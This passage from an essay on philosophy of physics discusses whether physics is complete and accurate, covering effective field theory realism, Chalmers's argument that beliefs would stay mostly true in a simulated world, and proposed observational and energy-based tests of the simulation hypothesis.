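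If an unknown influence raised the chance of one of two equally likely measurement results to 50.1 per cent, a physicist would need about six million trials to detect the change at five standard deviations. A subtler influence could keep the frequencies at exactly 50 per cent and affect only the order of the results, or correlate them with other events in a brain, and counting frequencies would never reveal it. The cutoff does not rule out such influences, because it limits how far unknown high-energy physics can change the amplitudes, while this loophole concerns how amplitudes lead to results.

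The philosopher James Fraser notes in *Towards a Realist View of Quantum Field Theory* that nobody has yet extended collapse models, which change the basic structure of quantum mechanics, to the field theories that work so well in particle physics. A defender of structured collapse therefore has no rival theory with a comparable record. This is some reason to doubt the existing proposals, but it is weaker evidence against a pattern that nobody has thought to look for.

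### Causes outside physics

The third loophole is that the world may not be entirely physical, in which case, Carroll says, "all bets are off". If a non-physical mind could move matter, some atoms in a brain would deviate from the Core Theory's predictions, and a precise enough measurement could in principle detect the deviation. If it couldn't move matter, it wouldn't threaten the theory's completeness. Carroll infers from the known laws that there is no life after death, but this inference assumes that the world is physical, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who rejects that assumption.

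The traditional difficulty is explaining how something non-physical could push something physical. The operator of a simulation could avoid this difficulty by editing the computer's memory. The edit could move an atom without any force known inside the simulation, just as the technician can stop the pilot's aircraft without any wind. Carroll's list doesn't mention this possibility, but it belongs with the third loophole because the cause lies outside the laws, although a perfect simulation wouldn't need a loophole.

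Carroll replies that sceptics must specify how the equation of the Core Theory should change, and what happens to the conservation of energy and the rule that probabilities add up to one. This is a fair demand of someone with a definite theory of the soul, but less fair to someone who only suspects that physicists have missed a principle, because nobody can write an equation for a principle that nobody has conceived.

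### Believing what stays stable

In related work, philosophers have asked which parts of an effective field theory we should believe if we know it fails at high energies. Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, argued that these theories can support a refined form of scientific realism, and Fraser developed a similar view. *Effective realism* is the view that we should believe a theory's claims if they account for its successful predictions and stay the same when the high-energy details vary.

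Fraser's main example is the correlation function, which measures how strongly field values at well-separated places are related. Adding small unknown interactions near the cutoff hardly affects these long-distance correlations, but changing the correlations would spoil the predictions for particle collisions. An effective realist therefore believes in the correlations and reserves judgement about what happens near the cutoff.

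On this view, we should sometimes disregard something that appears in the mathematics. To do certain calculations, physicists replace continuous spacetime with a grid, and a theorem then implies that each kind of matter particle has fifteen "mirror" partners. According to Dougherty's *Effective and selective realisms*, Williams takes the theory to describe one kind of particle, not sixteen, because the partners' properties depend on the grid spacing, which the physicist chose.

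This is a sensible policy for someone who expects physics to be wrong about the deepest level. But it doesn't establish that the theory is complete, because one can consistently believe that correlations between known fields are stable and that something else acts on those fields.

### Does the set of theories contain the truth?

When physicists show that low-energy predictions are stable, they vary the high-energy details only within some set of theories. Ruetsche (2018), in *Renormalization Group Realism*, argued that this only makes the sceptic's doubts "retreat a level". The sceptic can now doubt whether the set contains the true theory, instead of doubting a particular field theory. Rosaler and Harlander (2018), in *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory*, quote her as saying that the results are only as reassuring as the space of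 theories is comprehensive. *Can we "effectivize" spacetime?* (2023) points out that Ruetsche also proposed a version of effective realism herself.

Rigorous proofs exist for only a fairly small set of theories. In 1984 the physicist Joseph Polchinski proved that low-energy behaviour is insensitive to high-energy details in weakly interacting theories of a simple kind of field. Physicists believe that something similar holds for the Standard Model, but his proof doesn't cover it. The proof is even further from covering a theory of quantum gravity, which may not use fields at all.

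Freeborn (2023), in *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science*, distinguishes three ways a model can change. Scientists may revise its numbers, replace it with a model they were already considering, or replace it with one nobody had considered. In particle physics, examples would be a corrected mass, a new heavy particle, and a theory without quantum fields, respectively. Stability protects a theory's low-energy claims well against revised numbers and often against a new particle, but there is no general reason why it should protect them against an unconceived alternative.

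Newton's law of gravity shows what the problem looks like in practice. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, rewrites it as an effective theory. For a small body at distance r from a mass m, the acceleration becomes

a = −(Gm/r²)(1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + …)

where the a's are numbers to measure and r₀ is a short distance at which the series stops being useful. General relativity later gave r₀ as 2Gm/c², which is about 3 kilometres for the Sun. Mercury is some 58 million kilometres away, so r₀/r is only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ there. In this form Newton's law does carry a warning about where it will fail. But whoever writes the series this way has already guessed that the failure will come at short distances. If gravity had gone wrong where it is very weak, as some physicists have proposed, the extra terms would have been tiny exactly where they were needed. Rivat accepts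 that one may doubt whether extra terms can represent all new physics.

Fraser concedes that stability alone can't defeat a sceptic who argues from the history of overturned theories. But he suggests that present physicists may be better than their predecessors at exploring alternatives, because they can calculate how a change at one scale affects another. He also mentions the folk theorem as a possible reply to Ruetsche, since it covers any theory that satisfies the principles, even if it isn't a field theory. But the principles are results of science too, so a thorough sceptic will also doubt them.

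Butterfield argues instead that a theory accurate to one part in 10¹¹ gets so much right that later physicists will keep much of what its central principles claim. But the pilot's rule was nearly as accurate, even though there was no air. Great accuracy is therefore better evidence for the relations a theory describes than for its account of the things related.

Ruetsche is right that stability within a set of theories can't show that the set contains the truth. Still, the folk theorem improves the realist's position. With it, the realist's case depends on whether quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold at ordinary energies, rather than on whether the deepest theory is a quantum field theory, which nobody can test at present. Physicists have tested all three principles at those energies with great precision.

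### A change of units

Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, raises a more technical objection. She asks why the theories that describe our world so well are *renormalizable*, meaning that physicists can absorb all their infinities into a finite number of measured constants. Most possible field theories aren't renormalizable. The usual explanation is that nonrenormalizable interactions become negligible at low energies. Ruetsche argues that this explanation may depend largely on a choice of units.

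Take the φ⁶ term from the previous section and call its coupling g, which has units of 1/energy². To compare couplings with different units, physicists turn g into a plain number by multiplying it by the square of the cutoff:

g̃ = Λ²g

Suppose g is 10⁻²⁶ eV⁻² and the cutoff starts at 10¹³ eV, so that g̃ is 1. If the physicist lowers the cutoff to 10¹¹ eV, g̃ falls to 10⁻⁴, and the interaction seems to have become ten thousand times weaker. But g is constant in this example, and g̃ fell only because the factor multiplying g did. The physicist could have kept using 10¹³ eV to cancel the units, and g̃ would have stayed at 1.

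In a full calculation g changes too, but Polchinski's analysis supports the simple version as a good approximation. Ruetsche considers another way to reach the same result, which is to stretch the low-energy theory until it covers the original range of energies. She doubts this is appropriate, because physicists introduced the low-energy theory to describe a smaller range.

The objection weakens the explanation of renormalizability more than it weakens Carroll's estimate. The size of the effect in a process of energy E depends on gE², which is dimensionless. At 10 eV it is 10⁻²⁴, whichever cutoff the physicist used to define g̃. Carroll still has to assume that g isn't unexpectedly large, but his estimate already relied on that assumption before the objection.

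Ruetsche also objects that the usual explanation leads us to expect effective theories to be renormalizable, yet Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, a standard example of an effective theory, isn't. A realist can answer that beta decay, like fusion in the Sun, shows up because no stronger interaction has the same effect. This answer works, but only if the explanation claims that nonrenormalizable interactions are small, not that they are absent.

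### What an effective realist can believe in

Even if effective realism survives these objections, its supporters have to say what the stable parts of a theory describe. Rivat argues that the answer can't include continuous fields. Such a field has a separate value at every point, however close together the points are, but a theory with a cutoff of 10¹¹ eV is unreliable below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly a thousandth of the width of a proton. Believing in such a field would mean believing infinitely many claims about distances at which the theory probably fails. Rivat suggests that realists might instead call a description true at a given scale without calling it true outright.

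Correlation functions avoid this problem but have another. They are closely tied to the results of collisions, and Fraser discusses Ruetsche's objection that believing in them may therefore amount to little more than believing the data. Fraser thinks realists can answer this, but admits that they first need a clearer account of what exists above the deepest level.

Dougherty shows that it can be hard even to separate low energies from high ones. In quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, a simple cutoff stops the probabilities from adding up to one at every energy. Physicists avoid this with other methods, so it doesn't threaten the predictions, but realists must explain why the simple cutoff was the wrong one. Those who read the mathematics literally can reject that cutoff, but must then wait for a new formulation of the theory. Dougherty prefers to interpret each piece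 of mathematics by how physicists use it. This permits a more careful cutoff that works, although Dougherty admits that the approach needs a lot of development.

These disputes are about what exists, and none of them gives a reason to expect the Core Theory's tested predictions to fail. Any successor will have to reproduce those predictions, whatever principle it is based on. The theory's accuracy is therefore secure where physicists have tested it, and nearly as secure for untested processes involving a few particles at everyday energies. A failure there would mean that quantum mechanics, relativity or locality breaks down in conditions very like those in which all three have always held.

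Completeness is more conditional, because it requires that those principles hold throughout everyday life, even in matter as complicated as a brain, and that nothing outside the laws intervenes. Biologists and chemists can check the first condition one system at a time. The second is harder to check, since the pilot also had a long record without interference. An unknown principle could still affect everyday life, but only if it left no trace in the collider results, the torsion balance experiments or the other evidence so far, and mattered somewhere that nobody has measured carefully enough.

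## Which physical beliefs would be false if the world were simulated

Suppose that we live in a simulation that nobody interferes with and whose program follows the laws of physics exactly. Many people would say that physics had turned out to be false, because there would be only a computer and no electrons or galaxies. Chalmers thinks that electrons and galaxies would exist in such a simulation, and that most of what we believe about them would be true.

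### Chalmers's argument

A traditional argument for scepticism goes like this. We can't know that we aren't in a simulation. If we are in one, we don't have hands. So we can't know that we have hands. Most philosophers who reject the conclusion try to show that we can know we aren't in a simulation. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers instead denies that people in a simulation would lack hands. The view that their beliefs would be mostly true is called *veridicalism*.

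Some earlier veridicalists thought that an illusion nobody could ever discover isn't an illusion. Chalmers rejects this, because undiscoverable illusions make perfect sense to him. His own case depends on what the computer contains. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, a reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, lists the key premises of three separate arguments:

- If we are in a simulation, then someone created the physical world and it is made of bits.
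- Photons are whatever plays the photon role.
- Physical theories describe structure.

**A creator and a world of bits.** If physicists discovered a level of bits underneath the quarks, nobody would conclude that there were no tables. Nor would there be any fewer tables if a being outside space and time had created the universe, as many religious people believe. According to Chalmers, a simulated world is simply a world in which both of these things are true. (If our brains are outside the program, as the pilot's is, he adds a third hypothesis, that our minds are separate from the physical world but interact with it. Descartes believed something similar.)

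Chalmers uses two principles to answer the objection that a simulation of a thing isn't the thing. First, any computation detailed enough to simulate the physical world could turn out to be what real particles are made of. Second, it doesn't matter how the computation runs, or whether someone built it as a simulation. The computation must also cause our experiences in the right way, so a program with no observers connected to it is only a simulation.

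The second principle is easier to doubt. In a typical program, the processor reads the positions of two electrons, calculates a force and writes new numbers into memory, so the electrons don't push on each other directly. Chalmers replies that if we discovered that a god transmits every push in the physical world, we still wouldn't conclude that nothing has mass. This seems right. The first principle is demanding because Chalmers requires the computation to have an element for every particle. If a program leaves out electrons, the principle doesn't support the claim that they are real.

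Physicists identify photons by what they do, such as carrying the electromagnetic force and setting off detectors. Chalmers concludes that if patterns of bits do all this, then photons are patterns of bits. He compares this to the discovery that heat is the motion of molecules, which didn't show that heat was unreal.

The Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, but a perfect simulation of it might run on circuits weighing a few grams. Chalmers agrees that nothing in such a simulation has that mass. He thinks "mass" refers to whatever plays the mass role in the speaker's environment. If our world is unsimulated, then mass isn't a computational property, and the virtual building doesn't have it. If we have always lived in a simulation, then what we call mass has always been computational, and our Empire State Building has 331 million kilograms of it.

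If nothing plays a theoretical entity's role well enough, the entity doesn't exist. Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Something caused the effects they saw, but it was too different to count as phlogiston. Photons likewise wouldn't exist in a simulated world if being fundamental were an essential part of the photon role. Chalmers says it isn't, since we could learn that mass depends on something deeper and still believe in mass. He doesn't specify exactly what is essential, only that a core of principles matters more than the rest. That is enough to conclude that photons would exist in a perfect simulation, since the bits would do everything that photons do.

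**Structure.** To state the structure of a theory, Chalmers uses a method named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose a theory T relates mass, charge and distance to each other and to what people observe. Its Ramsey sentence replaces the three terms with variables:

T(mass, charge, distance) becomes ∃φ ∃ψ ∃χ T(φ, ψ, χ)

In words, there are three quantities, whatever they may be, that stand in the relations T describes. If the theory means only this, numbers in a computer's memory can make it true.

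In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that such a sentence is too easy to satisfy. Given enough objects, one can always define relations that fit by listing which objects stand in them. Chalmers therefore requires φ, ψ and χ to be reasonably natural properties, connected by laws or causes. This solves Newman's problem but makes it harder for a simulation to satisfy the sentence, because values in a data array are less natural than mass seems to be, and the laws connecting them hold only while the program runs. Chalmers admits he has no exact account of how natural a property must be.

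Chalmers also accepts that a simulated world differs from an unsimulated one in other ways. It contains a processor and much hidden machinery, it lies inside a larger world, and its designer might switch it off. But these are all additions, which can't falsify a claim such as "there is a two-kilogram object three metres from me". Chalmers limits his argument to positive claims like this. He concedes that some theoretical claims might be false in a simulation, such as that mass is fundamental or that the laws are unbreakable.

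Even if every step of Chalmers's argument succeeds, it shows only that the things physicists describe exist and behave as described. This leaves two of the three senses of "correct" unprotected. The argument doesn't show that a theory is complete, because completeness is the negative claim that *nothing else* matters, and it doesn't show that a theory is fundamental.

Even by Chalmers's standard, the simulated world of the pilot in the flight simulator contains no air. The program has numbers for the air's density and speed, but nothing that corresponds to the parts of a moving stream. If it tracked every molecule around the wing, and the pilot had always lived in the simulation, her world would contain air made of bits.

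### Whether space is more than structure

The philosopher Terry Horgan rejects Chalmers's conclusion because he thinks we are directly acquainted, through experience, with spatial properties such as shape and distance, and that we ascribe these properties to the objects around us. A brain connected to a simulation would have the same experiences and ascribe the same properties, but nothing around it would have them.

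Chalmers partly agrees. We experience space as a single container that is the same for everyone and obeys Euclid's geometry. He calls this "Edenic" space, after the Garden of Eden, and accepts that nothing in a simulation is located in it. But according to relativity, distances depend on how the observer is moving, so nothing in an unsimulated world is located in Edenic space either. Even so, the basketball player Michael Jordan is over six feet tall, just as apples are red even though they lack the simple, primitive redness they seem to have.

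Horgan accepts this treatment of colour but not of space, and also argues that digital relations are the wrong kind of thing to count as space in any sense. Chalmers finds it unclear why Horgan treats the two differently. Chalmers's point about relativity works well against anyone who thinks space is exactly as it appears, but less well against someone who thinks relativistic spacetime, though strange, resembles the space we experience far more than a memory chip does. Horgan's view also has a problem, because if nothing has the spatial properties we are acquainted with, he has to call our theories of space false even if they describe the mathematical structure of the world perfectly and all their predictions come true.

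The philosopher Christopher Peacocke argues against the idea that space is whatever plays the space role. Chalmers describes that role in terms of motion (things change location continuously), interaction (things affect each other more when they are close) and perception (things usually look as far away as they are). Peacocke imagines a flat world of sounds, in which each sound affects only sounds of similar pitch and can move smoothly from one pitch to another. Pitch then plays the motion and interaction parts of the role, but it isn't a dimension of space. So perception must be what distinguishes space from pitch, but Peacocke argues that we can't say what spatial perception is without already using the idea of space.

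Chalmers asks us to suppose that one of our own three spatial dimensions had always been pitch, and that pitch had caused our experiences of that dimension. He thinks we would say we had found out what the dimension was made of. He admits that the answer would be less clear if pitch played no part in perception. As for the circularity, he thinks we can recognise a spatial experience without first knowing what space is.

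This reply is good enough for a simulation, in which digital relations do cause our spatial experiences. It is less helpful to physicists who hope to derive space from something that isn't spatial. As Chalmers notes, they would prefer a definition of space that doesn't mention conscious experience.

### Whether the sceptic has lost anything

Avnur (2023), in *Veridicalism and Scepticism*, grants that Chalmers is right about tables but argues that this doesn't solve the sceptical problem. The sceptic says she doesn't know whether there is a table here. Chalmers can say that there is one, but he doesn't know whether it is a state of somebody's computer. Avnur thinks they are expressing the same ignorance. A sceptic could invent the word "tabby" for whatever causes table experiences and behaves as tables do. She would then know that there are tabbies without having learned anything new about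 the world.

Avnur calls a table "thin" if its existence is compatible with our being in a simulation, and "thick" if it isn't. In these terms, Chalmers has shown at most that we know about thin tables, which the sceptic never denied.

Avnur argues that if we can't rule out a simulation, science is "hopeless" on the question of what tables are ultimately made of, because the simulation's operators could have planted any evidence we find. One might object that not knowing this is normal scientific modesty, since people once didn't know that water was H₂O. Avnur answers that chemists were able to find that out.

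I think Avnur is right that Chalmers gives the sceptic no new information, but the word "tabby" makes thin knowledge sound emptier than it is. In a perfect simulation, the thin version of physics includes every mass, spectrum and reaction rate, because these all describe how things behave. It leaves out only what underlies that behaviour. Avnur's objection therefore shows how hard it could be for us to learn whether physics is fundamental, but gives no reason to think that physics is inaccurate. In his 2003 essay, Chalmers also argues only that our beliefs would be true in a simulation, not that they would amount to knowledge.

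### Simulated minds

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith doubts that a purely simulated person could be conscious. He suspects that experience depends on particular biological processes, such as the electrical oscillations produced when ions cross the membranes of neurons. A program could represent these oscillations without having them. Chalmers replies that the parts of a running computer really affect one another, so they can have the same pattern of activity as neurons. The copy needn't be exact, because neurons are noisy and one that fired a femtosecond late would still produce normal human behaviour.

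Godfrey-Smith (2024) answers in *Simulation Scenarios* that he was criticising the arguments for conscious simulations, some of which begin with a perfect copy of a brain. He gives a 10 per cent probability that conscious, roughly humanlike simulated people are possible. If they aren't, we can't be part of a program, although we could still be in the pilot's position, with our brains outside it. Their impossibility would make it less likely that we are simulated, but it wouldn't show that anything in physics would be false if we were.

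In *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, Summers and Arvan (2021) consider panpsychism, the view that consciousness or something like it is a basic feature of matter, and panqualityism, the view that qualities such as greenness belong to physical things themselves. If either is true, a digital computer may be unable to reproduce the relevant qualities. We could then be in a simulation only as brains connected to one, and the people we meet there might be programs that feel nothing. The grass might reflect the right wavelengths without having the quality of greenness. Summers and Arvan conclude that Chalmers is "half-right and half-wrong", because "grass is green" would be true as a claim about structure but false as a claim about the quality of greenness.

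The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a simulation might contain only one real mind. Chalmers takes this seriously because he is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness. If the people around us had no experiences, that would be a terrible thing to be wrong about, but it would not change the mass of a proton or the wavelengths that grass reflects.

### Simulations that deceive

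So far we have assumed that the program follows the laws of physics exactly and computes the whole universe. The philosophers Susan Schneider and Eric Schwitzgebel accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a perfect simulation would leave most of our beliefs true, but they object that we might be in an imperfect one.

Schneider suggests that an artificial intelligence might have made our world to deceive us and given it "fake laws". Chalmers takes these to be laws unlike those of the outer world. He replies that our beliefs are about the world we live in, and its laws are the ones the program follows. So, on his view, we would be ignorant of the outer world's laws but would not have false beliefs about them. This answer is fair, except that a physicist who believes the known laws govern *everything that exists* would be wrong.

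In a newspaper article, Schwitzgebel (2022) wrote that the simulation hypothesis should undermine our confidence about "the past, the future and the existence of Milwaukee". In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that if we are simulated, there is a significant chance the simulation is small or brief. It might contain a single city, with a false screen at the edge. People who left the city would stop existing, then reappear with false memories of a trip.

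Chalmers thinks a simulation of only one city would be hard to keep that small. If he comes home to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco, something must have produced them, and the obvious source is a detailed simulation of San Francisco. A long video call with someone in California requires a convincing simulation of that person. That person will talk about other people, who may also appear on video, so the program would soon contain most of the Earth.

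Chalmers also weighs small simulations against large ones by counting the people in them. If there were a million one-person simulations for every simulation of a billion people, the large simulations would still contain a thousand times as many people. Someone who knew only that she was simulated should therefore expect to be in a large one. Chalmers isn't very confident of this, and allows about a one in ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is a small one.

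Chalmers's argument about San Francisco supports beliefs about cities better than beliefs about other galaxies, because nobody has returned from another galaxy or spoken to anyone there. To fool astronomers, the simulation's operators need only produce the right light and other signals, which they might do without computing any stars. Chalmers accepts that beliefs about distant stars may be false in a *local* simulation, which computes only our surroundings in detail. A local simulation can also be extendible, with new places added when someone goes there.

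Beliefs about very small things could be false in a *macroscopic* simulation, which computes tables and planets but not particles. Its operators would have to make special arrangements for physics experiments. Chalmers says we might well deny that microscopic objects exist in such a world, though tables would still have mass.

The *Online Appendices for Reality+* explain why saving computation in this way is risky. If a bowl of ice melts while nobody is watching, the program may need to calculate only the temperature of the water a day later. If someone watches, the program needs to model the melting, and if someone films it for later analysis, the model must be far more detailed. A hurricane leaves traces on everything around it, and a simplified model would produce slightly wrong traces that someone might analyse. A program that never computes electrons must therefore imitate their effects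 in chemistry, electronics and much else, and it saves less computation the more closely it imitates them.

Our beliefs about the past could also be false. The operators might have started the program recently, with fossils in the ground and memories in our heads. In his 2003 essay, Chalmers says that our beliefs about the present would then be mostly true and our beliefs about the past would be false. In his later structuralism paper, he says that the operators would need some model of the remembered events to produce consistent memories, and he is inclined to think that this model would make many of our beliefs about the past true. That is plausible if the operators computed the whole history in detail, but then the simulation arguably began with that computation. If they only worked out where to put the fossils, it is hard to see how there could have been dinosaurs.

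Godfrey-Smith asks why anyone who suspects a simulation should trust memories that are "under the control of hidden agents with unknown motives". If the operators alter people's memories or reasoning, any belief could be false, including those that led to the suspicion. Chalmers sets this case aside because mind control is possible without a simulation. This is a reasonable way to divide up the problem, although he concedes that program code may be easier to manipulate than a brain.

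### Six claims in four kinds of simulation

The table assumes that Chalmers is right about structure, and that all the claims except the one about space would be true if our world were unsimulated. Physicists already doubt that space is fundamental. The recently started simulation follows the laws exactly from its first moment. In the last column, operators sometimes change the physical world but leave minds, instruments and records alone, and the program is otherwise perfect.

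| Claim | Perfect | Shortcut | Started recently | Operators intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proton has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron | True | Unsettled; false if the program contains no electrons | True | True |
| Space is fundamental | False | False | False | False |
| The universe is billions of years old | True | Unsettled; depends on how much of the past the program computed | False | True |
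| Distant galaxies contain stars | True | Unsettled; false if the program computes only their light | True | True |
| Energy is always conserved | True | Unsettled; rounding errors might create or destroy a little | True | False, unless every change balances |
| The laws will hold tomorrow | True by definition | Unsettled | True by definition | Unsettled |

Beliefs about space are false in every case because space in a simulation depends on relations between pieces of data. The outer world may have its own space, but we don't measure distances in it. Horgan would mark more beliefs in the table as false, starting with the belief that there are stars in distant galaxies, because he thinks nothing in a simulation is really distant.

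The age of the universe means its age in our own time, so cosmologists would not be wrong about the 13.8 billion years whether the computer took a week or much longer to simulate them. If the simulation started at a recent point in our time, galaxies could still contain stars now, but the light reaching our telescopes would never have left those stars, because the program would have had to start with the light already on its way.

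The claim about energy concerns isolated systems, since energy conservation is more complicated in an expanding universe. If a technician stops an aircraft in mid-air, its kinetic energy disappears unless the technician puts it somewhere else. The technician could balance the energy each time, but the aircraft would still have stopped without a force, which breaks another law.

A perfect simulation follows the laws of physics at all times by definition, so it will follow them tomorrow, but past tests can't show that a simulation is perfect. One that has been perfect until today and stops at midnight would have passed the same tests. Chalmers says that his argument doesn't address scepticism about induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. People in an unsimulated world face this problem too, but in a simulation someone could also switch off the computer.

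If the world were a perfect simulation, the only false physical belief would be that physics is fundamental. The predictions of physics would all hold, and nothing outside the simulation would affect them. Physics would be complete in this case by definition, but Chalmers's argument gives us no reason to think that our world fits the definition.

If the simulation started recently, physics would also be wrong about the past. Cosmologists who run their equations backwards from present observations would calculate a Big Bang that never happened, although their predictions about the future would be no less accurate.

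Shortcuts in the simulation can make physics wrong in all three senses. Predictions fail wherever the approximation is too crude, perhaps in places where nobody has looked closely. If the level of detail depends on who is watching, physics is also incomplete, because it leaves out something that affects what happens. And if the program contains no electrons, then it is false that electrons exist, as well as that they are fundamental. Carroll's prediction that nobody will discover that electrons don't exist might still come true in that case, but only because the error went undetected.

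If the simulation's operators intervene, physics is incomplete, just as the pause button made the pilot's rule incomplete. But physics is inaccurate only when and where the operators act.

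## Whether observation could show that the world is simulated, or that it is not

No experiment could detect a perfect simulation, but one that took shortcuts might leave traces, and some physicists have suggested where to look for them. Others have argued that known physics, or even logic, already rules out a simulation.

### A grid in space

*Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) describes the most detailed test. The idea comes from lattice QCD, in which physicists calculate the behaviour of quarks and gluons on a grid of points. The grids described in the paper were a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton), with points 0.045 to 0.18 femtometres apart. The amount of computation grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the grid and b the spacing, so halving the spacing multiplies the computation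 by 64. Programmers with limited resources would therefore have a reason not to make the grid much finer than they need. The paper assumes that our world is an early simulation of this type, run with limited computing power on a cubic grid, with no correction for the errors that the grid causes.

As far as anyone knows, the laws of physics are the same in every direction. On a cubic grid they can't be. The next point is a distance b away along the edge of a cube, but √3 b away along its long diagonal. A wave that is many grid steps long averages over this difference, while a wave only a few steps long moves differently along an edge than along a diagonal. For a massless particle of momentum k, in units where the energy would normally equal k, the formula that Beane and colleagues use gives approximately

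E ≈ k(1 − b²k²/12) along an edge

E ≈ k(1 − b²k²/18) along a long diagonal

If bk is 0.1, the two energies differ by about three parts in ten thousand. For visible light on a grid with a spacing of 10⁻²⁷ metres, they differ by a few parts in 10⁴², which nobody could measure. The test therefore needs the most energetic particles available.

Cosmic rays are mostly protons and heavier nuclei that reach the Earth from space. Above a certain energy, a proton loses energy by colliding with the faint microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang, so few such protons should reach us from far away. Observers do see fewer cosmic rays above that energy. A grid with spacing b would impose its own maximum energy, of about 1/b. If b were much more than 10⁻²⁷ metres, this maximum would be lower than the energies that detectors record, so b can't be much larger than that. Beane and colleagues put the microwave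 cutoff at 6 × 10²⁰ eV, about ten times the usual figure, but their limit on the spacing still holds because detectors have recorded single particles of around 3 × 10²⁰ eV. The limit is about a billion times smaller than the distances at which Carroll's version of the Core Theory stops being reliable, but still some 60 million times the Planck length, where physicists expect gravity to need a quantum theory.

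If the true spacing were close to this limit, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive unevenly, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. For example, the energy a microwave photon needs to slow a proton down would depend on the proton's direction. When the proton's momentum times the spacing is 0.3, the required energy is about 2.5 per cent higher for a proton moving along an edge of the cube than for one moving along a long diagonal. Nobody has reported such a pattern in the arrival directions of cosmic rays.

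Beane and colleagues also looked for a grid in precision measurements. They calculated that a spacing of about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ metres would account for the muon anomaly as it stood in 2012. They used this only to set a rough limit on the spacing. Their caution was justified, because the anomaly has since almost disappeared.

Finding no pattern excludes very little. Programmers can add terms that cancel a grid's largest errors, as physicists already do routinely in lattice QCD. Beane and colleagues concede that only the very earliest simulations would lack such corrections. The programmers might also use a finer grid, an irregular one or none at all, so anyone who believes in a simulation can blame the failed prediction on an assumption about the program. Beane and colleagues argue that simulators with finite resources must leave some space between the points, so it always remains possible for the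 people inside to discover the simulators. This argument assumes that there is a grid and puts no lower limit on the spacing.

### How much energy a simulation would need

The astrophysicist Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, tries to rule out a simulation by working out what it would cost if the outer world had the same physics as ours. According to a limit that physicists derived from the study of black holes, a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

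I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Thermodynamics then sets a minimum price for erasing a bit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature of the computer. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the microwave background, this is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. Vazza multiplies the two for three simulations.

| What the computer simulates | Finest detail | Bits | Minimum energy | For comparison |
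|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m (the Planck length) | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ J | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² J | Roughly what a globular cluster would release if all its stars turned into energy |
| The Earth at low resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ J | The Sun's output in two minutes |

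The first simulation is hopeless, and the second is hardly better, because the programmers would need about the same amount of energy again for each step of simulated time. After a million steps, they would have used the energy equivalent of the mass of the Milky Way.

The third case looks feasible except for its speed. Vazza bases its resolution on neutrinos with energies of up to 10¹⁷ eV, which can pass through the Earth and still be detected. He takes the wavelength of such a neutrino as the coarsest detail that could still reproduce these observations. Light crosses that distance in 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so the computer must update every bit more than 10³¹ times to simulate one second. The fastest computer that known physics allows is a black hole, which in Vazza's best case performs 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per bit per second. One second on the simulated Earth would take about 1.3 million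 years to compute. (The paper gives 14 million, but its figure of 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds equals 1.3 million years.) To run in real time, the computer would have to convert more than the mass of all the stars in the visible universe into energy every second.

These numbers are very sensitive to the assumptions. The formula gives the most information a region could hold, which may be far more than a simulation has to track. The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so the second simulation uses around 10²⁵ bits for each of them. Vazza accepts that fewer bits might be enough, but doubts that programmers could save several orders of magnitude. The time step matters even more. When Vazza tries a step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, roughly the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, the wait for one simulated second falls from over a million years to a few hours at most. The power needed is still comparable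 to that of a bright quasar. A simulation also doesn't have to keep up with real time, since the people inside wouldn't notice how long each second took.

Edge and Brown (2026), in a commentary published under the same title, object that Vazza chose the wrong target. In a blog post, Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they explain that Bostrom wrote in 2003 that simulating the whole universe at the quantum level was "obviously infeasible" without radically new physics. He proposed a shortcut simulation, which could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic details when somebody looked, so his computing estimates are far lower. Vazza anticipated this objection, replying that people who share a world and experiment in it need a consistent model of it, which soon grows into a model of the Earth down to very small scales. Edge and Brown say that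 he asserts this without arguing for it.

Edge and Brown have the better argument about neutrinos. A program only has to produce the right flashes in the detector. Physicists already simulate neutrinos crossing the Earth by following each path and calculating the chance of a collision along it, without dividing the rock into pieces as small as the neutrino's wavelength. Vazza's general point is stronger, because a shortcut saves less computation the more experiments it has to give the right results for. But the figures in the table don't measure how much computation a good shortcut would need.

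They also assume our physics. Vazza tests how much this matters by generating a million imaginary universes in which six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, vary over twenty orders of magnitude. In some of them, a civilisation could run the low-resolution Earth in real time on the local equivalent of one nuclear power station. Vazza concedes that nobody can test the hypothesis if the outer world has entirely different laws. He suggests that conscious creatures in the video game Pac-Man would probably measure energy in "Power Pellets" and never guess that gravity or a third dimension existed. His calculation is good evidence against one hypothesis, that someone in a universe like ours is simulating the Earth in full physical detail.

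### An argument from undecidability

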